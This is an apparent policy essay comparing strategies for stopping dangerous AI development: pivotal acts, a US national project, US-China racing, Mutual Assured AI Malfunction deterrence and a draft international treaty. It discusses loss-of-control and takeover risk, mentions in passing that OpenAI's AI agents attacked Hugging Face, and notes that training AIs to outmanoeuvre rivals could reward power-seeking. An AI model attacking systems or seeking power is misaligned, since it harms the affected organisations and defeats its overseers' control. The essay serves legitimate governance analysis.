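A rogue AI is hard to define in terms a detector can use. If the detector triggers too easily, it will destroy ordinary computers, and if it triggers too rarely, a careful AI will escape it. Engineers would have to keep updating it to recognise new kinds of AI, and each update gives an attacker another chance to compromise it. An emitter in the United States also can't stop an AI in Russia unless the emitter is a weapon that reaches across the border.

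Yudkowsky is therefore right that this system would need worldwide monitoring and some way of dealing with countries that refuse it, but a pivotal act would need both too. Burning the world's chips would achieve little if governments could rebuild the factories, so the laboratory would have to keep watching for new ones and be able to defeat any army that came to stop it. With an obedient AGI, it would answer to nobody and would in effect be a world government that nobody had chosen. States that each control the emitters on their own territory can at least restrain one another.

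### Whether the alternative is any easier

Responding to the first essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though they have plenty of ideas for regulating it and have seen frightening demonstrations of what it can do. He argued that this problem should be easier than AI, because everybody knows what a plague looks like and no huge industry depends on the research. He asked how a company's demonstrations would lead the world's governments to stop dangerous AI together.

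Wentworth also complained that Critch lists the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act. He thought a group that aims to act alone is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the years of hostile intention that must come before it.

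Bensinger made a related case at greater length under the second essay. He welcomes pivotal processes as an option but doesn't want people to treat pivotal acts as shameful, because humanity may need one. He expects a plan with many steps and participants to be slower and have more points of failure, and its flaws to be harder to see.

Bensinger also notes that "safer" can mean either that an actor is less likely to cause harm or that harm is less likely overall. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests but increased the risk of harm from Covid. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to destroy the world itself, but may make it more likely that somebody else will. Bensinger expects that once any group can build AGI, the world will have only a few years left unless something pivotal happens.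 He also expects careful groups to be slower than careless ones.

Bensinger estimates that if humanity is saved, there is about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. His main opponent in the exchange gives the same figure for planned pivotal acts. Neither derives the figure, so it mostly reflects each one's view that the other's plan is nearly hopeless.

Another commenter argued that the general advantages of a process are irrelevant unless somebody can name a good outcome that a process could reach. A reader of the first essay said more bluntly that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This objection is fair, and Critch's placeholder doesn't answer it. But his critics don't answer his point about intentions either. Wentworth says that other considerations outweigh it but gives no calculation, and Bensinger mostly argues that people should be free to discuss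 the subject.

The comparison Wentworth asks for must also include how hard it is to act alone. The laboratory would need to build an AGI that could overpower every government and align it well enough to trust it to do so, all within its lead over rivals, which is a few months by current measurements. MIRI itself has since turned away from such a project and towards governments, and now considers Critch's kind of route the less hopeless of the two.

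Demonstrations have still not persuaded governments as much as he hoped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites reports that President Trump was playing down calls for a slowdown in September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested that the two sides are describing a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build a godlike aligned AI in a basement would need no political ability, and someone who ruled the world would need no technical ability. Any real plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this framing. By the same reasoning, a powerful government with its own AI project could also be a candidate, though neither side had discussed this much.

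### A national project

Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project" in which the American government takes control of AI development at home and hinders it abroad. The government then races to build superintelligence and uses it to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a military lead so large that no other country could resist. With that lead, it could control AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher think the project would be far too dangerous, but they discuss it because they think the government may well attempt it. They compare it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which took about half a per cent of American output in its peak years.

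Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known advocate of such a race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for ever, and so would be tempted to break the treaty. He would rather the United States build a lead, then use part of it for safety work and use its stronger position to make other countries accept a safety regime.

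A government avoids some of the problems Critch describes. It already has lawful authority over the companies on its territory, so it does not need an AGI to close a data centre. It can also merge competing laboratories so that they stop racing one another. Barnett and Scher list central control over safeguards as an advantage of a single project, and point out that one project would be easier to halt than several. But the government's authority does not extend abroad, where its project has no more right to destroy a rival's chips than a private laboratory has, and the rival may have nuclear weapons.

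Barnett and Scher list seven ways for the project to fail, roughly in the order in which they would arise:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The lead is too small | China overtakes the United States |
| Dangerous abilities spread | Terrorists obtain an AI that helps them make biological weapons |
| War | Russia threatens nuclear war if the United States tries to start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI |
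| Technical limits | Further progress needs more computing power than the country owns |
| Misalignment | Alignment turns out to be easy, but the developers rush and fail anyway |
| No decisive advantage | Even a superintelligence can't prevent nuclear retaliation |
| Failure of government | Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the steps needed to secure the world are too invasive for anyone to approve |

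Any one of these seven failures would defeat the project, and several would be catastrophic. If the project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, and the chances were independent, it would avoid all seven less than half the time. At 80 per cent, it would succeed about one time in five. But the failures are connected, and reducing the risk of one often raises the risk of another. For example, the project can protect its lead by hurrying, but that makes misalignment more likely and alarms other countries.

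The last two failures are the most relevant to stopping rivals, because they could happen even if the United States had a perfectly aligned superintelligence. Somebody would still have to find a way to use it that foreign governments couldn't resist and Americans would permit. Barnett and Scher ask how little interference in other countries, such as surveillance by AI, would be enough to keep the world stable. This is the same monitoring problem that Yudkowsky raised about the immune system.

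If a government pursued the project anyway, they think it might reduce the danger by aiming for one strategic capability, which could require a less intelligent AI than a general race to superintelligence would. It could also gain a large economic advantage by using AIs to replace ordinary workers, without using them for AI research. But they advise turning the project into an effort to halt dangerous development worldwide instead. Some of the preparations, such as controls on chip exports and better protection for model weights, would be useful either way, so a government could begin them without having decided to race.

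### The dangers of racing another state

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. The simplest is that the country that starts the race may lose it. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States.

A race could also cause a war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, which may tempt a government to let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side might expect to win. If one side's AIs seemed to be improving themselves rapidly, the other might attack while it still could.

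Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a country would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a race would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

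These doubts are less reassuring for someone who wants a national project to succeed. A rival that doesn't believe in superintelligence has little reason to attack, but that reason grows as the project becomes more convincing. Critch's point about intentions therefore applies to states too, and they can react more destructively than companies can.

The third danger is that people lose control of AI. A country that puts winning first has less time and money for safety research, is more likely to keep its work secret, and finds it harder to cooperate with its rival on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the two-developer game, this official sees a rival's victory as about as bad as extinction,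 so both sides may race even when each attempt is very dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not attacking first. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. The United States would also have to want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues think that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

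Stopping Chinese projects would not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The leading developer would have to stop any that came close to building a dangerous system, and keep doing so as new projects appeared.

The race may not have started. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see as much secrecy or control of technology as in the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't publicly appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing has been promoted almost entirely by American-linked actors. Some of them may believe it, but technology companies also have an interest in promoting it. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia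 to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States was. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, a national project might provoke the rival effort it was meant to beat. This weakens the case for racing much more than the case for stopping dangerous development, because Chinese companies could eventually build a dangerous AI without any national plan to win. They have already released open-weight models only months behind the leaders.

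Rendall and colleagues recommend that the two countries do safety research together, which might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. Whoever built a superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it. Neither country would have to overpower the other, but a developer in either could still ignore the findings.

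## Whether deterrence can replace force

A state that can't overpower a rival may still be able to wreck the rival's AI project. If every government expected others to wreck its attempt to build a superintelligence, they might all decide it wasn't worth attempting, and nobody would have to use force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang centre *Superintelligence Strategy* on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the nuclear powers during the Cold War.

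### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States starts a project that could soon produce a superintelligence. China's government would have two reasons to fear it. If the Americans keep control of the AI, they could use it to dominate China, and if they lose control, the AI could destroy China along with everyone else. An American promise to use the AI peacefully wouldn't help much, because nobody could enforce it once the project had succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect China to act before then, and the United States to do the same if China is ahead.

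The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state might begin by covertly sabotaging a rival's training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether stronger ones are needed.

Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that people often confuse two claims about MAIM. One is a prediction that threats and sabotage will keep any country from building a superintelligence alone. The other is that governments should want this, because rivals who restrain each other can improve their AIs slowly and safely together. Someone could believe the prediction and dread that outcome, but Hendrycks and colleagues defend both claims. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja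 argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, so they should make the process more orderly by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack and letting inspectors in.

Deterrence can work only if states can see and damage one another's projects, recognise when a project is getting too close to a threshold, and roughly agree on where that threshold is.

### Seeing a rival's project

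Barnett and Scher analyse a similar situation, which they call "Threat of Sabotage". They think governments can probably see and damage one another's projects fairly easily today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They worry mainly that this could change in ways that are hard to predict.

Counting chips may already be a poor way to tell how close a project is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that cost much less to develop than comparable American models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Satellite images would not reveal a better algorithm. An intelligence service would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and their governments might spread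 false information to make progress look slower than it was.

A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. Such mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a government watches 20 large projects, one of which is dangerous. Its analysts have a 90 per cent chance of spotting the dangerous one and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about each of the others. About two in three alarms would be false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, more than four in five alarms would be genuine.

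Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, speaking for himself and not for the whole institute, objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, but it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it see. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology and need little encouragement to do more. States could start with crude knowledge, such as where the largest data centres are, and demand better access later.

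This makes the circle less of a problem, but states would then make their first threats when they knew least and false alarms were most likely. Spying could also make matters worse, because spies who learn how a rival's AI works can pass the methods to their own country's developers. Even excellent spies can learn only what the developer knows, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

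### Keeping projects open to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to sabotage. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that it would be hard to put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

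Abecassis accepts that states can damage a rival's AI project but doubts that they can stop it. Developers closely track a model's performance during training, so they may notice sabotage early, and they can restore a copy saved before it began. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to reach different kinds of hardware run by different companies, which could turn off the power when they noticed it. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He concedes that this is a small sample.

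Missiles would do more damage, but there are many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might not need to hit them all, since losing the largest few data centres could set a project back considerably. But Mazarr's objection becomes stronger as a developer spreads its chips across more sites.

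Good security also makes the threat more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that an advanced project could use many AIs to find and fix its own security holes. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a worried government would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a nuclear power.

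According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM needs security that keeps terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing a model but still lets foreign governments see the project's progress and sabotage it. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM shouldn't want AI companies to reach level 5, the top of a common scale of cybersecurity. Supporters should also want data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

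That middle level of security would be hard to maintain. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so criminal groups will soon be able to try attacks that previously only a state could manage. A state that can get in to sabotage a model can probably also copy it. A rival that expects to copy the leader's model has less to fear from the leader, and so less reason to sabotage the project. If it copied the model instead, two governments would have the dangerous AI.

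MAIM wouldn't work forever, even if companies kept their security at exactly the right level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to slow progress without permanently halting it, because algorithms and chips would keep improving. In the earlier illustration, tenfold yearly gains would cut the number of chips needed from 320,000 to 320 within three years. An air force can find a building with 320,000 chips, but 320 would fit in one room and be harder to find.

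### Agreeing on a threshold

The main threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human help. A recursion could set off a fast takeoff, but it may have no clear beginning. A laboratory might let AIs do 30 per cent of its research this year, half next year, and 80 per cent the year after. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", because no single step seems large enough to start a fight over. A foreign government would have to judge this progress from a distance, when even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. A model trained to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research, and new tools can make a finished model more capable.

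Abecassis also worries that the recursion might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections the recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to test the threshold.

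The comparison with an attack on the American power grid isn't very close. Improving its products doesn't bring a company any nearer to blacking out the grid, so rivals can easily stay well short of doing that. But an AI company moves towards automated research in the normal course of business, because each step saves it money. For a vague threat to stop it, somebody would have to be willing to attack over one of those steps.

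Both sides must also believe that superintelligence is dangerous or would let one country dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe this. A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy won't understand why its rival is threatening its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect security officials to learn quickly, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. When Mazarr wrote, though, neither government seemed to expect a sudden decisive moment. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model.

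Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to reach some fields much earlier than others, so no single moment would give one country absolute power. If he is right, governments have less reason to attack one another, but they also have no threshold to enforce under MAIM. A misaligned AI could still emerge at one of those steps.

Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. A line there would be far easier to monitor and would give an attacker more time to act. But it would also rule out much of the useful AI that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep.

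### Whether the threat would be large enough

Even a threat that everyone believes may not be frightening enough. Let *V* be what a state thinks it would gain by winning, *C* the cost of its project, and *q* the chance that sabotage stops it. If sabotage costs the state nothing but the project, trying is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

If victory is worth 50 times the cost of the project, sabotage must succeed more than 98 per cent of the time to make the project unprofitable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe victory as lasting dominance over every rival, so it could be worth far more than 50 times the cost.

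*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes a similar objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. It argues that a state that halts its own project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Military theorists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will be worse off even if it succeeds. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can prevent success reliably enough, and fears that states would add punishment to compensate. In one example, if sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, the attacker must also threaten that each time it stops a project, it will inflict extra damage worth at least four times the project's cost. That probably means attacking targets other than AI, which is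 much more likely to start a war.

The threat is somewhat stronger than the formula implies, for two reasons. Leaders often dislike risk, and may refuse a gamble that looks good on average if they expect to lose a huge investment and perhaps provoke a war. The threat is also mutual, so a state that holds back has less reason to fear that its rival will win, and much of *V* comes from that fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A state that insists on racing will have to spend money protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. It may choose slower and safer methods if rivals single out automated research for the harshest response. If it keeps refusing talks and inspections, its rivals will at least have warning of its intentions. These are real benefits, but a slower race and better warning help only if somebody uses the extra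 time well.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the prediction, with China as the country responding to an American project:

| Step | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, it delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
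| All three | about 25% |

These are one person's judgements, and he sees the arrangement then lasting for years as a separate question. Six months would also be much shorter than the 17 months of safety research in Gan's scenario.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD deters states from using a weapon they already have. MAIM would deter them from building one, and most of the other differences follow from this:

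| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack, which nobody can mistake for ordinary business | A judgement that a rival's research has gone too far |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the AI is ready |
| What keeps it stable | Each side can still retaliate after being hit | Each side's projects stay open to attack |
| What a state gives up by complying | The chance to use its weapons first | The project itself, and whatever it hoped to gain |
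| Whether the victim must know who did it | Yes, or it can't retaliate | No, because fear of anonymous sabotage can also deter |
| Effect of technical progress | The bomb remains easy to recognise | Dangerous projects become smaller and harder to find |

Mazarr considers the third difference the most serious. Nuclear powers had little reason to strike first because the other side would still have enough weapons to destroy them. Under MAIM a state has to strike first, since an attack that comes too late is useless. A state that finished a superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so each side would have a reason to hurry.

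Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that MAIM lacks features of MAD such as reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM was never meant to work through retaliation. They regard the parallel with MAD as mainly a teaching aid, and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

Iran is the better comparison for timing, but it is not an encouraging one for deterrence, because threats alone did not persuade Iran to stop its programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do. The case shows that a strong state can repeatedly set back a weaker state's programme by force. For MAIM to work, states of similar strength must get the same result without using much force.

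### Whether it would make war more likely

Barnett and Scher rate each of their four scenarios on how much of each major danger it involves. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. "Light-Touch" means private companies carry on with little government interference.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
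| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements and favour the halt. Each rating also applies only if its scenario comes about. The low rating for misuse, for instance, makes sense only if security keeps terrorists out. The comparison is still useful because it puts the danger of war as high under mutual sabotage as in a national race, even though it puts the danger of losing control lower.

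A war could start by mistake if one government believed its rival was about to finish developing its AI and knew that waiting might be fatal. That government would also know that the rival might expect an attack and be preparing its own. Rehman and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr quotes their earlier essay.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics are describing what happens when countries race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a war if it no longer hoped to sabotage its rivals' projects or steal their models. They argue that agreed steps and regular talks make a dangerous situation calmer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, saying they can't tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

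If governments are already close to attacking one another's data centres, talks about thresholds can only help. But Mazarr believes they aren't considering such attacks yet, and if he is right, a public doctrine of sabotage might give them the idea.

### Who would not be deterred

To deter developers, a state has to know that they exist and where to find them. It may not know either of these things about a small group, especially once a few hundred chips are enough to build dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect MAIM to deal with such groups. They rely instead on nonproliferation, another part of their strategy, to deny these groups the means to build it.

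Deterrence may work even on developers who think their AI is safe, because a chief executive who dismisses the idea of misaligned AI may still fear losing a data centre. But foreign governments would be threatening the company's government, which would then have to pass a law or give an order to stop the company. That government might instead let the company continue because it feared falling behind.

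MAIM also discourages large leads more reliably than it discourages dangerous AI. If two countries approached superintelligence at the same speed, neither could expect to dominate the other, and the strongest motive for sabotage would disappear. Each might still fear that the other would lose control of its AI. But a government that trusts its own developers to control such a system will probably find it hard to believe that a rival using similar methods can't. Both countries could then develop dangerous AI without either provoking the other to sabotage it.

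Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would not deter a misaligned AI, because its threat is aimed at the people who might build one. MAIM could even make such an AI more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how each country might train its AIs to watch and outmanoeuvre its enemies, which would reward the AIs for seeking power. They consider the overall effect unclear, since countries would train AIs to favour their own side anyway and slower AI development would leave more time for alignment research.

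### Prevention by threat

Some of the critics want a different kind of deterrence. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI, and make their societies resilient. Each would also hide, disperse and defend its data centres so that it could still retaliate against a country that attacked it with a superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI industry.

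Mazarr's plan is a real alternative to stopping rivals, because everyone remains free to build. It is also much closer to MAD than MAIM is. But it relies on the owner of a superintelligence controlling it and fearing retaliation, so it offers little protection from an AI that nobody controls. The plan's dispersed and hardened data centres would also make such an AI harder to switch off. A government can't fully prepare for both plans, because Mazarr's needs AI projects to be safe from attack and MAIM needs them to be exposed.

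MAIM is a way of stopping rivals. If it works, nobody builds a superintelligence until the states able to wreck the project allow it. This is coercive prevention even if no state ever attacks, because developers who never agreed to it would also have to obey. It could make force rare, but only while everyone believes that states can and will use it. If a country tests the threat, its rivals must either attack or let the project continue.

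MAIM differs from a pivotal act in who stops AI development. Governments can threaten a data centre without having their own AGI, and the threat restrains the leading developer as much as its followers. MAIM therefore fits the weak form of the claim, that somebody must stop dangerous AI development, but does not support the strong form, that the leading developer must do it.

Yudkowsky proposed something similar in *TIME* magazine in 2023, but with force as the last step in a legal process. He called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. Its members would, as Abecassis quotes him, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A country outside the agreement would at least know the rule in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that MAIM will lead to enforceable agreements, and they expect states to need it for only some years, until they have a more reliable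 way to check on one another.

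## Whether agreements can do the stopping

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that joint restraint would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Since 2024 MIRI has asked governments to stop both.

The most detailed proposal for stopping AI development by agreement is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI and bans research that would make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist.

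They start with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the treaty has to restrain everyone, including countries that never sign it.

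### What the draft treaty would forbid

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

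| What the treaty limits | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model, with monitoring | 10²² operations | The developer must report the run and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty | 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model at all | 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions such as safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars |
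| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent | The owner must move them to a declared site that inspectors can visit |

The ban starts below the scale that developers already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and because better methods will get more out of the same amount of training by the time a treaty takes effect. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but they couldn't retrain them extensively.

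Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, sixteen chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it to a declared site. They would also update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

Limits on computing power would soon lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training methods that could evade the monitoring. It would also ban funding, teaching and publishing such research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

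Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative because a single invention can undo years of careful monitoring. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft mainly restricts training, because in August 2025 existing AIs didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that if existing AIs could contribute much, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which is much more intrusive. The assumption that they can't now looks outdated. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, so a treaty signed now might need the more intrusive checks from the start.

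### What the coalition could do to outsiders

Countries outside the treaty could not legally own AI chips that might lead to a superintelligence, or the factories that make them. The coalition would enforce this first through export controls. A country that joined could keep using its chips under supervision, which would be the main incentive to join.

If a country still seemed to be building a superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions" under the draft. Except in an emergency, members would first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Unauthorised AI development above the limits would count as an attempt to build a superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

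The draft also requires the attacker to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and forbids it from annexing territory or using the attack to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

A member country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip factories. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build a superintelligence.

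Scher and colleagues point to precedents such as Stuxnet, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

### How MIRI compares the treaty with the alternatives

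A halt is the only one of the four scenarios that Barnett and Scher rate low on more than one danger, but the ratings assume that governments have already achieved it. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, whereas the present course, in which governments interfere little, has the advantage of being the default. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent without a halt and 10 per cent with one, and an attempt to achieve one has a 5 per cent chance of success. The attempt then lowers the risk only from 50 to 48 per cent. That would still be an enormous benefit for a diplomatic campaign, provided that failure didn't make matters worse, but it is much smaller than the benefit of a halt already achieved.

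Barnett and Scher also call a halt "not a complete strategy", because people would still have to decide what to do with the extra time. Their immediate request is for the "off-switch" that MIRI proposed in 2024, which would let governments impose a halt. They think even people who see no need for a halt should want governments to have this ability, since the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism.

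### Less restrictive designs

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a recommendation called *AI 2040*, or Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal, in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier development so that neither has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

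According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country would first publicly declare its computing infrastructure. All countries would then stop new training runs, probably by checking that chips were only running existing models. After long negotiations, training would resume under the new rules.

Plan A therefore includes a temporary halt. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a following decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, while keeping the whole process reversible. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Under the plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

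The AI Futures Project thinks a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, would almost certainly collapse within years or decades. The race would then resume, perhaps when relations between governments were worse. It also thinks that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely it would be that somebody secretly built a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would object that Plan A takes a large risk when training resumes, because it needs AI to help solve alignment before AI becomes too dangerous. They doubt that early AGIs could do this quickly or that anyone could justifiably trust the results. The two sides disagree partly about how well a long halt would hold and partly about how much useful safety research people can get from AIs more capable than today's, and someone pessimistic about both has no good plan to choose.

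The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. Governments would agree in advance to pause frontier development for a short time once AI reached a set threshold, and countries would use the pause to negotiate treaties about what should follow. A government that doubts the danger would give up little by agreeing, because nothing would stop until AI reached the threshold.

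The weakness is that people might recognise the threshold too late. In response to similar proposals to "pause later", Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will acquire dangerous abilities. Once somebody has trained such an AI, stopping further training is no longer enough. Unless governments had done most of the drafting beforehand, a short convention would also have to settle in weeks what usually takes arms control negotiators years.

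Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for less at first. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate worldwide. That month, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it.

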